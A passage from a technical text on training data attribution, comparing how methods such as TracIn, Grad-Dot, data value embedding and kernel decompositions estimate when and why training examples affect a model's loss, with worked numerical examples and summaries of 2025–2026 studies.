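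A method can predict loss curves well and still be poor at finding mislabeled examples. Chai and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 40% of a set of film reviews, then ranked all the reviews by self-influence. GPTfluence found about as many of the wrong labels as random checking did, and TracInCP found slightly more. However, correcting the labels that GPTfluence flagged led to higher test accuracy.

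### Benchmarks that include TracIn

A poor benchmark result for "TracIn" may come from a version that uses only the final checkpoint and so leaves out an example's influence earlier in training. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which tests methods on image generators and GPT-2, uses "TracIn" for this version of TracInCP, which other papers call Grad-Dot.

Using more checkpoints doesn't always help. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight text collections, then retrained it without each collection in turn. When the collections were equally large, the scores from TracIn, which uses several checkpoints, had correlations with the true effects of 0.21 for toxic statements, 0.08 for biased sentences and 0.59 for false answers. The correlations for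 Grad-Dot, which uses one checkpoint, were −0.12, 0.42 and 0.16 respectively. When the sizes differed, TracIn's correlations dropped to −0.19 for toxic statements and 0.08 for false answers. With only eight collections, these correlations are imprecise, but they don't support using TracIn to make decisions about whole datasets.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether methods can find the documents that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks among its top N.

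On the invented functions, most gradient methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, stayed below 0.35. TRAK started at about 0.9 with one document per fact but fell below 0.1 with 50. BM25, a word-matching formula used in search engines, did well throughout because the functions had unique names.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the output error. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the right token, then

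gradient of the cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds are −log(p / (1 − p)). Once the model knows a fact, p is close to 1 at the very token that states it, so this token contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. The rest of the document then drowns it out.

Using log-odds gradients and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document both improved Grad-Dot's recall in one difficult setting, which had 50 documents per fact and distracting texts that imitated the queries. Without these changes, recall was 0.01. Counting only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00.

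This is a large improvement, but without the factor 1 − p, the dot product no longer estimates how much a step lowered the loss. The recall test also requires a method to rank all 50 documents at the top, even though removing any one of them would hardly matter, so a method with perfect TSLOO scores could fail it. On an existing benchmark that does involve retraining, log-odds gradients improved the results of Grad-Dot, TRAK and EK-FAC by a factor of up to 4.9, so the change seems to help estimate the effect of removal too.

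Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compare the scores of different methods and find that those relying on different information, such as gradients, internal activations or shared wording, agree little on how to rank the full training set. They suggest that these methods still do about equally well in practical applications because the methods agree on the relative importance of documents. If so, good results in data selection are weak evidence that a method's other scores are correct.

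### Does a poor removal score refute TracIn?

Garima and colleagues defined TracIn as a way to divide the loss changes during a run among the training examples. One can therefore defend it by arguing that TSLOO and the LDS test it for something it wasn't designed to measure. The run on A, C and B, where C has the label 0, shows that this defense has merit.

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised TracIn | 0.375 | −0.156 | 0.211 |
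| TSLOO | 0.055 | −0.039 | 0.211 |

Idealised TracIn makes no errors here, since it records exactly what happened at each step. Its Spearman correlation with TSLOO is still only 0.5, because the two methods rank A and B in opposite orders. A fairer test compares the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step and checks whether the scores add up to the total fall in loss. Garima and colleagues made the step-by-step comparison and found a correlation of 0.978.

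The reply doesn't help someone who uses TracIn to decide which examples to delete. It also doesn't apply to Grad-Dot, which doesn't divide the changes in any training run among the training examples.

The gradient products in first-order TracIn should add up to the fall in loss, but they don't for models trained with Adam, so Guu and colleagues had to rescale them. Using Adam's actual updates instead would correct the total, at least to first order, but some of the credit would still go to the wrong examples because each update includes gradients from earlier steps.

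## When in training an example matters

In the run on A, C and B, idealised TracIn ranks A above B, while TSLOO ranks B above A. Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure the effect of a visit at different times.

Any statement about when an example matters involves two training steps, the one at which the run visits the example and the one at which we measure that visit's effect on the query's loss. For instance, "early examples matter most" can mean that early visits lower the loss most when they happen or that removing them would change the finished model most, and either can be true without the other.

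### Time of visit and time of measurement

In the two-step worked example, removing the visit to A raises the query's loss by 0.375 when measured right after that step, but by only 0.09375 when measured after the run has also trained on B.

Each entry in the next table is the rise in the query's loss from removing one visit in the run on A, C and B.

| Visit removed | Measured after A | Measured after C | Measured after B |
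|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.055 |
| C | – | −0.156 | −0.039 |
| B | – | – | 0.211 |

The diagonal contains the terms of idealised TracIn. The last column contains the TSLOO scores, which SGD-influence and data value embedding estimate. Each row shows how the effect of one visit changes as training continues. The effects shrink in this table, but in the two-parameter model f(x) = abx, A's effect grew from 0.012 to 0.026 when the run trained on B.

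TracInCP does not fit exactly anywhere in the table. Garima and colleagues interpret it as measuring the immediate effect of a hypothetical visit to the example at each checkpoint. Many studies of timing similarly estimate, at a long series of checkpoints, how much a step on the example would help at that moment. A static influence function does not include a time at which the example is visited.

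With Adam, even the diagonal is less clear-cut, because the running average of gradients takes in only a tenth of each new gradient when β₁ is 0.9. If everything else in the update stays constant, a visit produces a tenth of its eventual parameter change at its own step, just over half within seven steps and 90% within 22. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) analyses this delay by comparing two AdamW runs that differ in a single gradient and then share all their minibatches. It tracks the difference in loss over a fixed number of later steps and records its peak size, when the peak occurs and its sign. The paper's derivation shows that the effect can grow for several steps before it fades, even when the training dynamics are stable, so a measurement right after the visit can miss most of it. The running average of squared gradients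 can reinforce or oppose the original push.

### Three phases in a language-model run

Wang and colleagues used data value embedding to compare visits by their effect on the final model, which corresponds to the last column of the table. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, scored the training examples with the Pile's validation set as the query, and averaged the scores in each minibatch. The averages were very high for a brief opening phase, while the loss was falling fast. They then stayed low for a long stretch, which the paper calls a basin, before rising gradually until the end of training.

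How much an example matters depends on the size of its gradient when training visits it and on how much of its effect later steps erase. Gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly over roughly the first 2,000 iterations. Examples from this opening phase start with a large effect, and later steps don't erase all of it because their gradients are much smaller. In the basin, gradients change little from one step to the next, so an example's influence depends mainly on how many steps remain. Examples visited earlier in the basin have more steps after them to erase their effect.

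These two quantities are enough to produce the pattern, as a made-up run shows. If 20,000 steps remain after the opening phase and each removes 0.01% of the remaining effect, an effect from the start keeps 13.5% of its size. An opening example with a gradient of 10 then ends with an effect of 1.35. Soon after the opening phase, gradients have shrunk to 1, and an example visited then ends with an effect of 0.135. With the same gradient, an example visited halfway through ends with 0.37 and one visited at the very end with 1, so the effect rises late in training even if the later data is no better.

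Wang and colleagues also followed groups of examples along the rows. They divided the run into segments and stored a matrix for each that maps a difference in parameters at the start of the segment to the resulting difference at its end. Multiplying an embedding by these matrices gives its value at any checkpoint. Examples from the opening phase lost much of their influence as training went on, but still ended with more influence than later examples. The influence of examples from the basin declined until it was lower than that of the examples that came after them.

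They call the decline saturation and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a model learned before. They reason that an example loses most influence when later examples resemble it, so the later examples could have taught the same thing. But their formula can't support this distinction, because the outer product it uses for the curvature is the same for a gradient and its exact opposite. A later example that contradicts the first therefore erases as much of its effect as a copy would. In the run on A, C and B, the steps on C and B each halve the parameter gap left by removing A, even though B is identical to A and C has the opposite label.

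The appendix supports the explanation with a curve calculated by assuming that gradients from different steps are orthogonal. If that were strictly true, the recursion behind the embeddings would subtract nothing, and no example would lose influence. The curve declines only because the calculation also treats the example's own gradient as random, with a component in every direction.

### What the learning rate hides

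Wang and colleagues divide each score by the learning rate at the visit to compare batches fairly. The curve therefore shows influence per unit of learning rate, not the effect of removing the visit. The learning rate in their run rose to its maximum over the first 2,000 iterations, then fell along a cosine curve. If the rise was linear, the rate at iteration 20 was a hundredth of the maximum. An example visited then could have ten times the normalised score of one visited at the peak but only a tenth of that example's effect on the final model. Without the normalisation, the late rise in influence may also be smaller or absent.

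Normalised scores help identify when in training good data would have the most effect if the learning rate were constant. Someone who wants to know which visits shaped an existing model needs to multiply the scores by the learning rate again.

The method's assumption of SGD also matters most in the opening phase. Under SGD, large early gradients produce correspondingly large updates, but Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, whose rescaling prevents this. The scores therefore probably exaggerate the influence of examples in the opening phase.

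The three phases also appeared when GPT-2 was trained from scratch on the same part of the Pile and on WikiText-103. When training began from a pretrained GPT-2, the late rise disappeared on the Pile but not on WikiText-103, which the model saw three times. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting on WikiText-103. The rise may have disappeared on the Pile because a pretrained model's gradients are so small that later steps erase little, but the researchers don't test this.

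### Selecting data only in some phases

The curves come from estimated scores for an unaltered training run. Wang and colleagues then tested the idea by changing when they selected data. During selection periods, they drew twice as many candidates as each batch needed and trained on the half whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity to those of a small validation batch. Outside these periods, they drew batches at random.

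Selecting training examples only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, while using less than a fifth of the compute for selection. The compute for training itself stays the same. Selecting in the first 2,000 iterations alone gave about half the improvement.

This is the best evidence for the phases, since it comes from the measured loss of real models and doesn't depend on the SGD formula. It shows that selection in the middle adds little when there is also selection before and after. It doesn't show whether selection in the middle would achieve little by itself, but a run with selection only between iterations 2,000 and 20,000 would settle that.

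The figures are also not quite consistent. A saving of more than four-fifths implies a run shorter than 22,500 iterations. But the paper reports that the opening phase is less than 4% of training, and if that phase lasts 2,000 iterations, the run must be longer than 50,000. The test of the opening phase may have used a period shorter than 2,000 iterations.

### A peak in the middle of training

A later study finds the largest contributions in the middle of training. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, do without a query. They measure how far each step moves the parameters toward the ones the run ends with:

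contribution of step t = ‖θ_T − θₜ‖² − ‖θ_T − θₜ₊₁‖²

This method is idealised TracIn with the squared distance to the final parameters in place of the query's loss, so the contributions add up to the squared distance between the first and last parameters. The method divides a step among its examples by treating the update as plain SGD and using saved checkpoints.

The measure was applied to 18 training runs of Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Almost no examples moved the model away from its final parameters before step 70,000, but 8–10% did so near the end.

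The two studies measure different things at different times, so this doesn't refute the three phases. Nishida and colleagues measure progress at the visit and don't divide by the learning rate, while Wang and colleagues measure the effect on the final loss and do divide by it. Part of the late decline also follows from the definition of progress. As the model nears its final parameters, there is less distance left to cover, so a step of a given size can contribute less. A step can also lower the loss a lot while barely moving the parameters, and Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that distance doesn't directly measure behaviour.

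The ranking of examples also depends on the choice of endpoint. Using the checkpoint from step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.997), but using much earlier checkpoints changed it markedly. An example that brings the model closer to its state at step 30,000 may not bring it closer to its final state.

### Different kinds of data at different times

Nishida and colleagues tested whether the same kinds of examples matter throughout training, which an average over a batch can't show. They sorted training texts into 26 subject areas and looked at the 5% with the highest contributions and the 5% with the lowest in each part of the run. Science and computing texts made up many of the lowest contributors in the first half of training. Later, their share of the lowest group fell and their share of the highest group rose, while books and literature became more common in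 the lowest group. The pattern was similar across model sizes and random seeds, except in one run already known to be unstable. Some of the changes came earlier in larger models.

Difficult texts, as measured by a large trained model's perplexity, contributed most in the middle of training. During that period, the hardest fifth accounted for about 25% of the rescaled contributions, compared with 20% early and late in training. This only partly fits the common idea that training should progress from easy to difficult material.

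Using the loss on texts from one subject instead of the distance, as in TracIn, did not consistently reproduce the shift from literature to science. Early in training, the top scores went disproportionately to texts from the same subject as the queries, especially for science. Which data matter at a given time therefore depends on what we measure. Science texts can help a model learn science early on even if they don't move its parameters toward their final values.

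The early results are also the least certain. The researchers recomputed every step in three short stretches of a small model's training and compared the exact scores with the checkpoint scores. The correlation was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 later and 0.95 near the end. A checkpoint approximates nearby steps poorly while the parameters and the tangent kernel are changing quickly.

Garima and colleagues noticed a simpler form of this in 2020. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with wrong labels, they ranked the images by self-influence at each of three checkpoints and counted the mislabelled images of each true class in the top 10%. They found more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. They suggest that the network learns to recognise different classes at different times.

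The formula for self-influence makes this plausible. A frog labelled as a deer has a small output error while the network can't yet recognise frogs and gives every class a similar probability. The error grows when the network recognises the frog and gives the wrong label a low probability, then shrinks as the network memorises that label. A mislabelled image should stand out only between recognition and memorisation. A search for wrong labels that uses only one checkpoint will therefore miss mislabelled images in classes where this period has ended or not yet begun.

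Using several checkpoints helps, but TracInCP weights them by learning rate. Under this run's schedule, the 150th checkpoint got a tenth of the 30th's weight, and the 270th got a thousandth of it. Even with equal weights, checking each class separately would be sensible, since a good overall result can hide poor results for one class.

### An example that helps and later harms

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that such changes are to be expected when a network learns in stages. (This is a different group from the one that tested MAGIC on arithmetic.) They measure influence at a checkpoint by sampling many slightly different sets of parameters around it. The sampler takes gradient steps with random noise added, and a restoring force keeps it near the checkpoint. The score of a training example z for a query z′ is the covariance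 of their losses across the samples:

score(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(θ, z), ℓ(θ, z′)]

If the two losses tend to fall together, the score is positive and the example is helpful. Lee and colleagues call the negative of this quantity the Bayesian influence function, so their signs are the opposite of those here.

If the samples stay close enough to the checkpoint for both losses to be linear, the covariance of the losses is ∇ℓ(θ, z′)ᵀ S ∇ℓ(θ, z), where S is the covariance matrix of the sampled parameters. If the samples scatter equally in all directions, this is proportional to one term of TracInCP without the learning rate. If the curvature of the loss limits the scatter, S behaves like a damped inverse Hessian, and the score resembles a static influence function computed at that checkpoint.

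In either case, the score concerns a hypothetical change at the checkpoint. A gradient trace follows the updates the run actually made, and its terms add up approximately to the fall in the query's loss. The covariances don't add up to any such change in loss, but they can be computed for examples the run hasn't trained on yet.

The theoretical part of the paper predicts that influence peaks when a model moves from one stage to the next. Suppose the samples are divided between two kinds of solution, with a share π in the new one. The division adds to the covariance

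π(1 − π) × (change in the loss on z) × (change in the loss on z′)

where the changes are those between the old solution and the new. If the new solution lowers the two losses by 2 and 1, the added term is 0.18 when π is 0.1 and 0.5 when π is one half, after which it declines. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, so a transition can also reverse the sign of the score. The argument comes from singular learning theory, which describes how an idealised Bayesian learner switches between solutions as it receives more data. Lee and colleagues name the gap between such a learner and SGD as their main theoretical limitation.

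The predictions were tested on a toy dataset of eight living things with 15 features between them. The network receives only the identity of an object and has to output the object's features. It has two layers and no nonlinearity, and the relevant part of its mathematics is known exactly. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. It learns each distinction along an S-shaped curve like that of the two-parameter model.

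Training on the dog example at first improved the network's predictions for the sparrow and later made them worse. The product of the two examples' errors and the tangent kernel between them explains why. In this network, the kernel between two different objects reduces to the dot product of their hidden activations, which is positive as long as the network represents them similarly. With just three features (animal, mammal and bird), the labels are (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (1, 0, 1) for the sparrow.

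| Stage | Output for both | Error on dog | Error on sparrow | Dot product of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| Knows they are animals | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

In the first stage, the dog and sparrow examples both push the network's outputs toward "animal". In the second, the dog example pushes the outputs for all animals toward "mammal", which is wrong for the sparrow. Once the network has learned the difference, the errors vanish, and so does the examples' influence.

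Lee and colleagues warn that methods such as TracIn may hide when an example matters, because help in one stage of training and harm in another can cancel out in the total. This is true of the total, but TracIn computes a term for each visit or checkpoint before adding them up, and one can plot these terms instead.

### Removing and emphasising data at chosen times

To check the measure, Lee and colleagues retrained the toy network without the dog and recorded the losses on the other objects throughout training. The differences from the original run had a similar shape to the covariance scores. The published curves use the sampler settings that best matched the retraining, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Retraining also removes every visit to the dog, so the difference at any moment reflects all the visits up to then.

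A second experiment tested the timing by removing the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs, with starting points 200 epochs apart, and adding up the change in the other losses during each gap. Removing the dog hurt learning of the cat most at around epoch 3,000, when the network was learning what the two had in common. Removing it helped most at around epoch 6,000, when the network was learning to tell them apart. The most sensitive period came earlier for the sparrow than for the cat. These times matched the peaks in the influence scores.

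The experiment does intervene on training, but it measures the loss during the gap, so it confirms only the immediate effects, which tracing estimates. The network can learn this dataset perfectly, and a gap of 100 epochs would probably have little effect by the end of training. A visit can have its greatest influence when it happens and still have almost no TSLOO.

For language models, Lee and colleagues sorted tokens by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and parts of words. One class was tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the same text, such as a surname that follows a first name for the second time. Models learn to continue such patterns with components called induction heads. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the influence of these tokens on one another began to strengthen after about 128 training steps, peaked at around 30,000 steps and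 then fell. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but the effect soon became harmful in both directions.

These curves are observations of existing checkpoints. The peak coincides with the development of induction heads that other researchers had found in Pythia models, but that doesn't show that the tokens affected the model more at that time. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps in each of several runs, and multiplied the loss on pattern-completing tokens by four during a different 500-step period in each run.

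Without extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the periods starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. It had little effect in the period starting at step 2,000, and in earlier periods it delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Emphasizing the right data too early can therefore do harm. This pattern matched the influence scores among these tokens in the unaltered run, which were still low in the early periods and rising quickly in the later ones.

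This is stronger evidence than the curves because the runs shared the same initial parameters and data order and differed only in the timing of the extra weight. But with only one initialisation, we don't know how much the results would vary with another. A simple rule, such as emphasising data shortly before the ability usually appears, might also choose the right period without influence scores.

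### Moving the data

The most direct way to test how much timing matters is to move the same data to another part of the training run. Several 2026 studies do this and support the view that order matters, but their results don't point to a single best time.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on texts in random order with models trained on texts sorted by three measures of linguistic difficulty. A statistical analysis of the training curves showed the same sequence of phases in every order, but the order changed how long each phase lasted and which data the model saw during it. This fits the idea that the model's state determines the phases, and that an example's effect depends on the phase in which the model sees it. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, but the differences between orders shrank as model size increased.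 Sorting by difficulty also sorted the texts by source, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and source.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) places a block of training on abstract data, called STACK, before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. The researchers then trained the models on question answering. STACK helped most before pretraining and less during it. After pretraining, it brought no average improvement, even with the best learning rate they tried. This result fits a highly influential early phase of training but not a late rise in influence. The conflict is limited, since Wang and colleagues measured how ordinary text affected the loss on similar text, while STACK is a different kind of data and was tested on a later task. Repeating STACK at three further points had mixed effects.

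Early data can also change how well a model learns from later data. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) uses the term primacy bias for cases where early data make later data harder to fit, and finds that training in successive stages favours large models because of this bias. When an early example affects later steps in this way, idealised TracIn credits the effect to the later examples, as it did with B in the two-parameter model, while TSLOO includes it in the early example's score.

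*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) provides the cleanest test of how later data change the effect of earlier data. The researchers planted invented emails containing secret codes in the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They kept 64 of these emails in fixed positions, where each appeared eight times, the last about 95% of the way through training. A second group of 64 similar emails last appeared at either around 90% or around 99%.

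They measured memorisation by exposure, a logarithmic score that rises by 1 each time the correct code's rank among all possible codes halves. Placing the second group before the first instead of after it raised exposure for 86% of the fixed emails, over three random seeds. The median increase was 4.77 on a scale that ends at 13.29, which corresponds to a rank about 27 times better. Without the second group, median exposure fell between those of the two orderings, so similar emails seem to have increased memorisation when they came first and reduced it when they came last.

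The result confirms that later, similar data can weaken the effect of earlier data. But it is hard to explain as saturation in Wang and colleagues' sense. If each email had its own code, as is usual in such tests, the later emails couldn't have taught the model the earlier codes, so they must have made the model worse at recalling those codes, which is closer to forgetting.

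## Why an example matters

When training visits an example, the immediate effect on the query's loss is, to first order, the learning rate times three factors: the output error on the example, the tangent kernel between the two inputs, and the output error on the query. A score can therefore be high because the model was wrong on the example, because the example's gradient resembles the query's, or because the model was still wrong on the query.

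This example uses a spam filter with a single output, trained with cross-entropy. The output error is the predicted probability of spam minus the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for a legitimate message. The query is a spam message about a parcel refund, and the filter gives it a 40% probability of being spam. The kernel values below are invented.

| Training message | Error on the message | Kernel | Error on the query | Product |
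|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the query, labelled spam, rated 95% | −0.05 | 10 | −0.6 | 0.30 |
| Lottery scam, labelled spam, rated 10% | −0.9 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.54 |
| Real parcel notice, labelled legitimate, rated 40% | 0.4 | 8 | −0.6 | −1.92 |
| Lottery scam again, once the filter rates the query 98% | −0.9 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The near-copy scores less than the lottery scam because the filter has almost nothing left to learn from it. The real parcel notice is a strong opponent although it resembles the query. If someone had labelled it spam, its error would be −0.6 and its product 2.88, so whether this message helps or harms depends only on its label. In the last row, the lottery scam's score is close to zero because the filter has already learned the query.

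With a single output, the error on the query is the same for every training example at a given checkpoint. It can reverse their ranking there but can't otherwise change it. It also determines how much each checkpoint counts in a TracIn total. In the two-step worked example, the kernel was the same for A and B, but A received four times as much credit because the error on the query and the error on the training example were both twice as large at A's step.

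### Classification with several classes

Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides by the sum. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, write the effect of one SGD step on the query's probabilities as

change in probabilities ≈ η A(x′) K(x′, x) (target − prediction on x)

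For an ordinary label, the last factor is minus the output error. The matrix A contains the derivatives of the query's probabilities q with respect to its outputs. Its diagonal entries are qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and its other entries are −qᵢqⱼ.

These entries are small when the model is nearly certain, even if it is wrong. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.01. Raising its output by a small amount raises the probability by only 0.0099 times that amount, but lowers the loss by 0.99 times that amount. At a probability of 0.5, the factors are 0.25 and 0.5. An example can therefore have a large effect on the query's loss but little effect on its probability, so ranking examples by their effect on the loss may give a different order than ranking them by their effect on the probability.

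The errors are now vectors, so the role of the label is less simple. If the kernel matrix is k times the identity matrix, as in the infinite-width limit, the score is ηk times the dot product of the two error vectors. When the model assigns equal probabilities to three classes, that dot product is 0.67 if the two labels agree and −0.33 if they differ.

Two examples with different labels can still help each other. If the model gives probabilities of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) on both inputs, and the correct labels are the first class for one and the second for the other, the errors are (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.9, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.46. Training on either example helps the other because both train the model to give the third class less probability.

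### Examples that help, hinder or duplicate one another

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *lpNTK*, wanted a measure of how two labelled examples interact that wouldn't fade once the model had fitted them. They keep the signs of the errors and discard the sizes. For an example with label y, let s(y) be a vector with +1 at the label and −1 at every other class. With C classes, their labelled kernel is

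(1/C) s(y′)ᵀ K(x′, x) s(y)

They compute it at the checkpoint with the best validation performance. If the value is positive, they call the examples interchangeable, because learning one improves the prediction on the other. A value near zero means the examples are unrelated, and a negative value means they are contradictory.

Guo and colleagues found contradictory pairs to be rare in practice. The formula may be part of the reason. If the kernel matrix is again k times the identity, two identical inputs get a value of k when their labels match and k(C − 4)/C when they differ. With ten classes, the second value is 0.6k, so the pair counts as interchangeable even though the labels conflict. The two sign vectors agree on the eight classes that neither example belongs to, and those agreements outweigh the disagreements on the other two. Real kernel matrices have other nonzero entries, so this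 calculation doesn't prove that the formula makes contradictory pairs rare, but it is a reason not to treat a positive value as proof that two examples help each other.

Guo and colleagues used a variant with 1 − 1/C at the label and −1/C elsewhere to predict which images a network would forget. An image counts as forgotten when the network classifies it correctly before an update and wrongly afterwards. The variant's values are the error sizes of a model that gives all classes the same probability, and under the same assumption they do produce a negative value for conflicting labels. The variant predicted forgetting better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, it caught 69.5% of forgetting events, and 49.5% of its predictions were right. On MNIST, the figures were 59.0% and 42.7%.

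Another experiment shows that an example's difficulty depends largely on the rest of the data. Guo and colleagues measured an image's difficulty as its training loss summed over all epochs. They trained a network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, then split the same images into smaller sets and trained a separate network on each. When each set held a quarter of the images, the difficulties had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the full run. The correlation fell to 0.28 with a sixty-fourth of the images per set, and to 0.04 with one image per class. Adding images that were interchangeable with a chosen image also made that image easier to learn.

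The labelled kernel can also be used to find redundant examples, which are those whose kernel value with some other example exceeds their value with themselves. Removing the redundant images from CIFAR-10 left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.17% instead of 93.28%. Choosing the images with an unlabelled kernel lowered accuracy to 90.93%, which is good evidence that labels belong in the measure. After a tenth of the largest remaining cluster was also removed, bringing the total to about 20% of the data, accuracy rose slightly, to 93.55%.

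However, this test doesn't quite detect duplicates. The labelled kernel is a dot product of two vectors, so an example's value with an exact copy equals its value with itself, and the test marks neither as redundant. An example's value with another exceeds its value with itself only if the other has a longer vector pointing in a similar direction. The test therefore favours removing examples with small output gradients.

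### What fine-tuning does to answers outside the training data

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same decomposition to language models. A text is a series of classifications, one per token, so the effect of one text on another is a sum over pairs of tokens. The paper studies how training on one answer to a prompt changes the probability of other answers to the same prompt.

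In the study, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes in detail, researchers fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of response during training. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of them became more likely at first and then less likely. Answers with their words shuffled became less likely from early on.

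Two of the three factors explain this. A rephrasing has a large kernel with the trained answer, so each training step at first raises the rephrasing's probability. But probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the trained answer's probability takes probability from everything else. As the model fits the trained answer, the error shrinks and the upward push on rephrasings weakens until it no longer makes up for that loss. Scrambled text has a small kernel with the trained answer, so it never gets much of a push.

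Unlike the other responses, the preferred answer to a different training prompt kept gaining probability throughout, even though it didn't answer the question. The model was also training on that answer with its proper prompt, and part of the effect carried over to this one. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model responds to question A with facts or phrases from the answer to question B.

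The control makes the explanation credible, since the log-probability of good answers to prompts outside the training set did rise and fall. But the log-probability of a whole wrong answer can rise a lot while the answer remains too unlikely for the model ever to produce. A direct test would be to remove question B from the training data and count how often its facts turn up in answers to question A.

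The decomposition also helps explain a problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. If it runs for too long, the preferred answers can become less likely too. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and we train it against the last one. This reverses an ordinary training step, so it raises each other token's output in proportion to that token's probability. If a step changes the outputs by exactly the error vector, the new probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens lose probability even though we didn't train against them, and the most likely token gains all the probability that the others lose.

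Ordinary training updates weaken as the model learns because the error shrinks, whereas updates against a token strengthen because the error grows toward its maximum as the token becomes less likely. If the preferred and rejected tokens appeared in the same context, the two updates would cancel for all the other tokens, and the preferred token would still become more likely. But the two answers soon diverge, and after that the updates apply in different contexts.

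Later papers build on this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the decomposition to models that process images and text, and finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer was already easy to reject. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions of high curvature, along which training against an answer makes the errors grow fastest.

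### Self-influence and memorisation

When the query is the training example itself, the two errors are the same and the kernel is the squared length of the output gradient. High self-influence therefore means that the model was badly wrong on the example at many of the training steps that used it, that its output on the example was sensitive to the parameters, or both. Garima and colleagues relied on this in their mislabelling experiment.

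Ren and colleagues describe the process that makes mislabelled examples stand out. They tracked the predictions for individual training examples, first on artificial data and then on CIFAR-10. The prediction for a mislabelled example first moved toward the true class and only later turned toward the given label. Early in training, the errors on similar examples are large, so updates on those examples have the most influence and move the prediction toward the true class. Once the model fits them, their errors vanish, and updates on the mislabelled example itself move its prediction toward the given label.

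A small linear model reproduces this and shows what self-influence measures. Ten examples share one feature, and each also has a feature of its own. Nine are labelled 1, and the tenth is mislabelled −1. An eleventh example, labelled 1, has two features that no other example has. All features have the value 1, the weights start at zero, and the loss is half the squared error. Training takes very small steps, each using all the examples. The kernel is 2 between an example and itself, 1 between any two of the first ten, and 0 between the eleventh and the rest.

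| Example | Self-influence | Contribution of the others | Fall in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| The mislabelled one | 2.82 | −2.32 | 0.50 |
| The unusual one | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The output on the mislabelled example first rises to 0.40, toward its neighbours' label, and then falls to −1. Its self-influence is more than five times the fall in its loss because training on it also had to offset the increase in loss caused by the other nine examples. For a typical example, most of the fall in loss came from training on the others. The unusual example is correctly labelled, but the model could learn it only by training on it. In that sense, the model has memorised both the unusual and the mislabelled example.

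The mislabelled example has the highest self-influence here, but no general threshold separates errors from rare cases, which may be worth keeping when cleaning data. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Feldman that a classifier has to memorise unusual examples to approach the best possible accuracy. Comparing an example's self-influence with the total fall in its loss may help to distinguish errors from rare cases. In this model, only the mislabelled example has a self-influence greater than that total. With large steps or Adam, the scores no longer add up as neatly, so the comparison would need testing before anyone relied on it.

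The measure fails when many examples are mislabeled. If five of the ten related examples were labeled −1, all ten would have a self-influence of exactly 1, so the scores would not show which half was wrong. This may partly explain why Chai and colleagues found self-influence little better than random checking when 40% of their film reviews were mislabeled.

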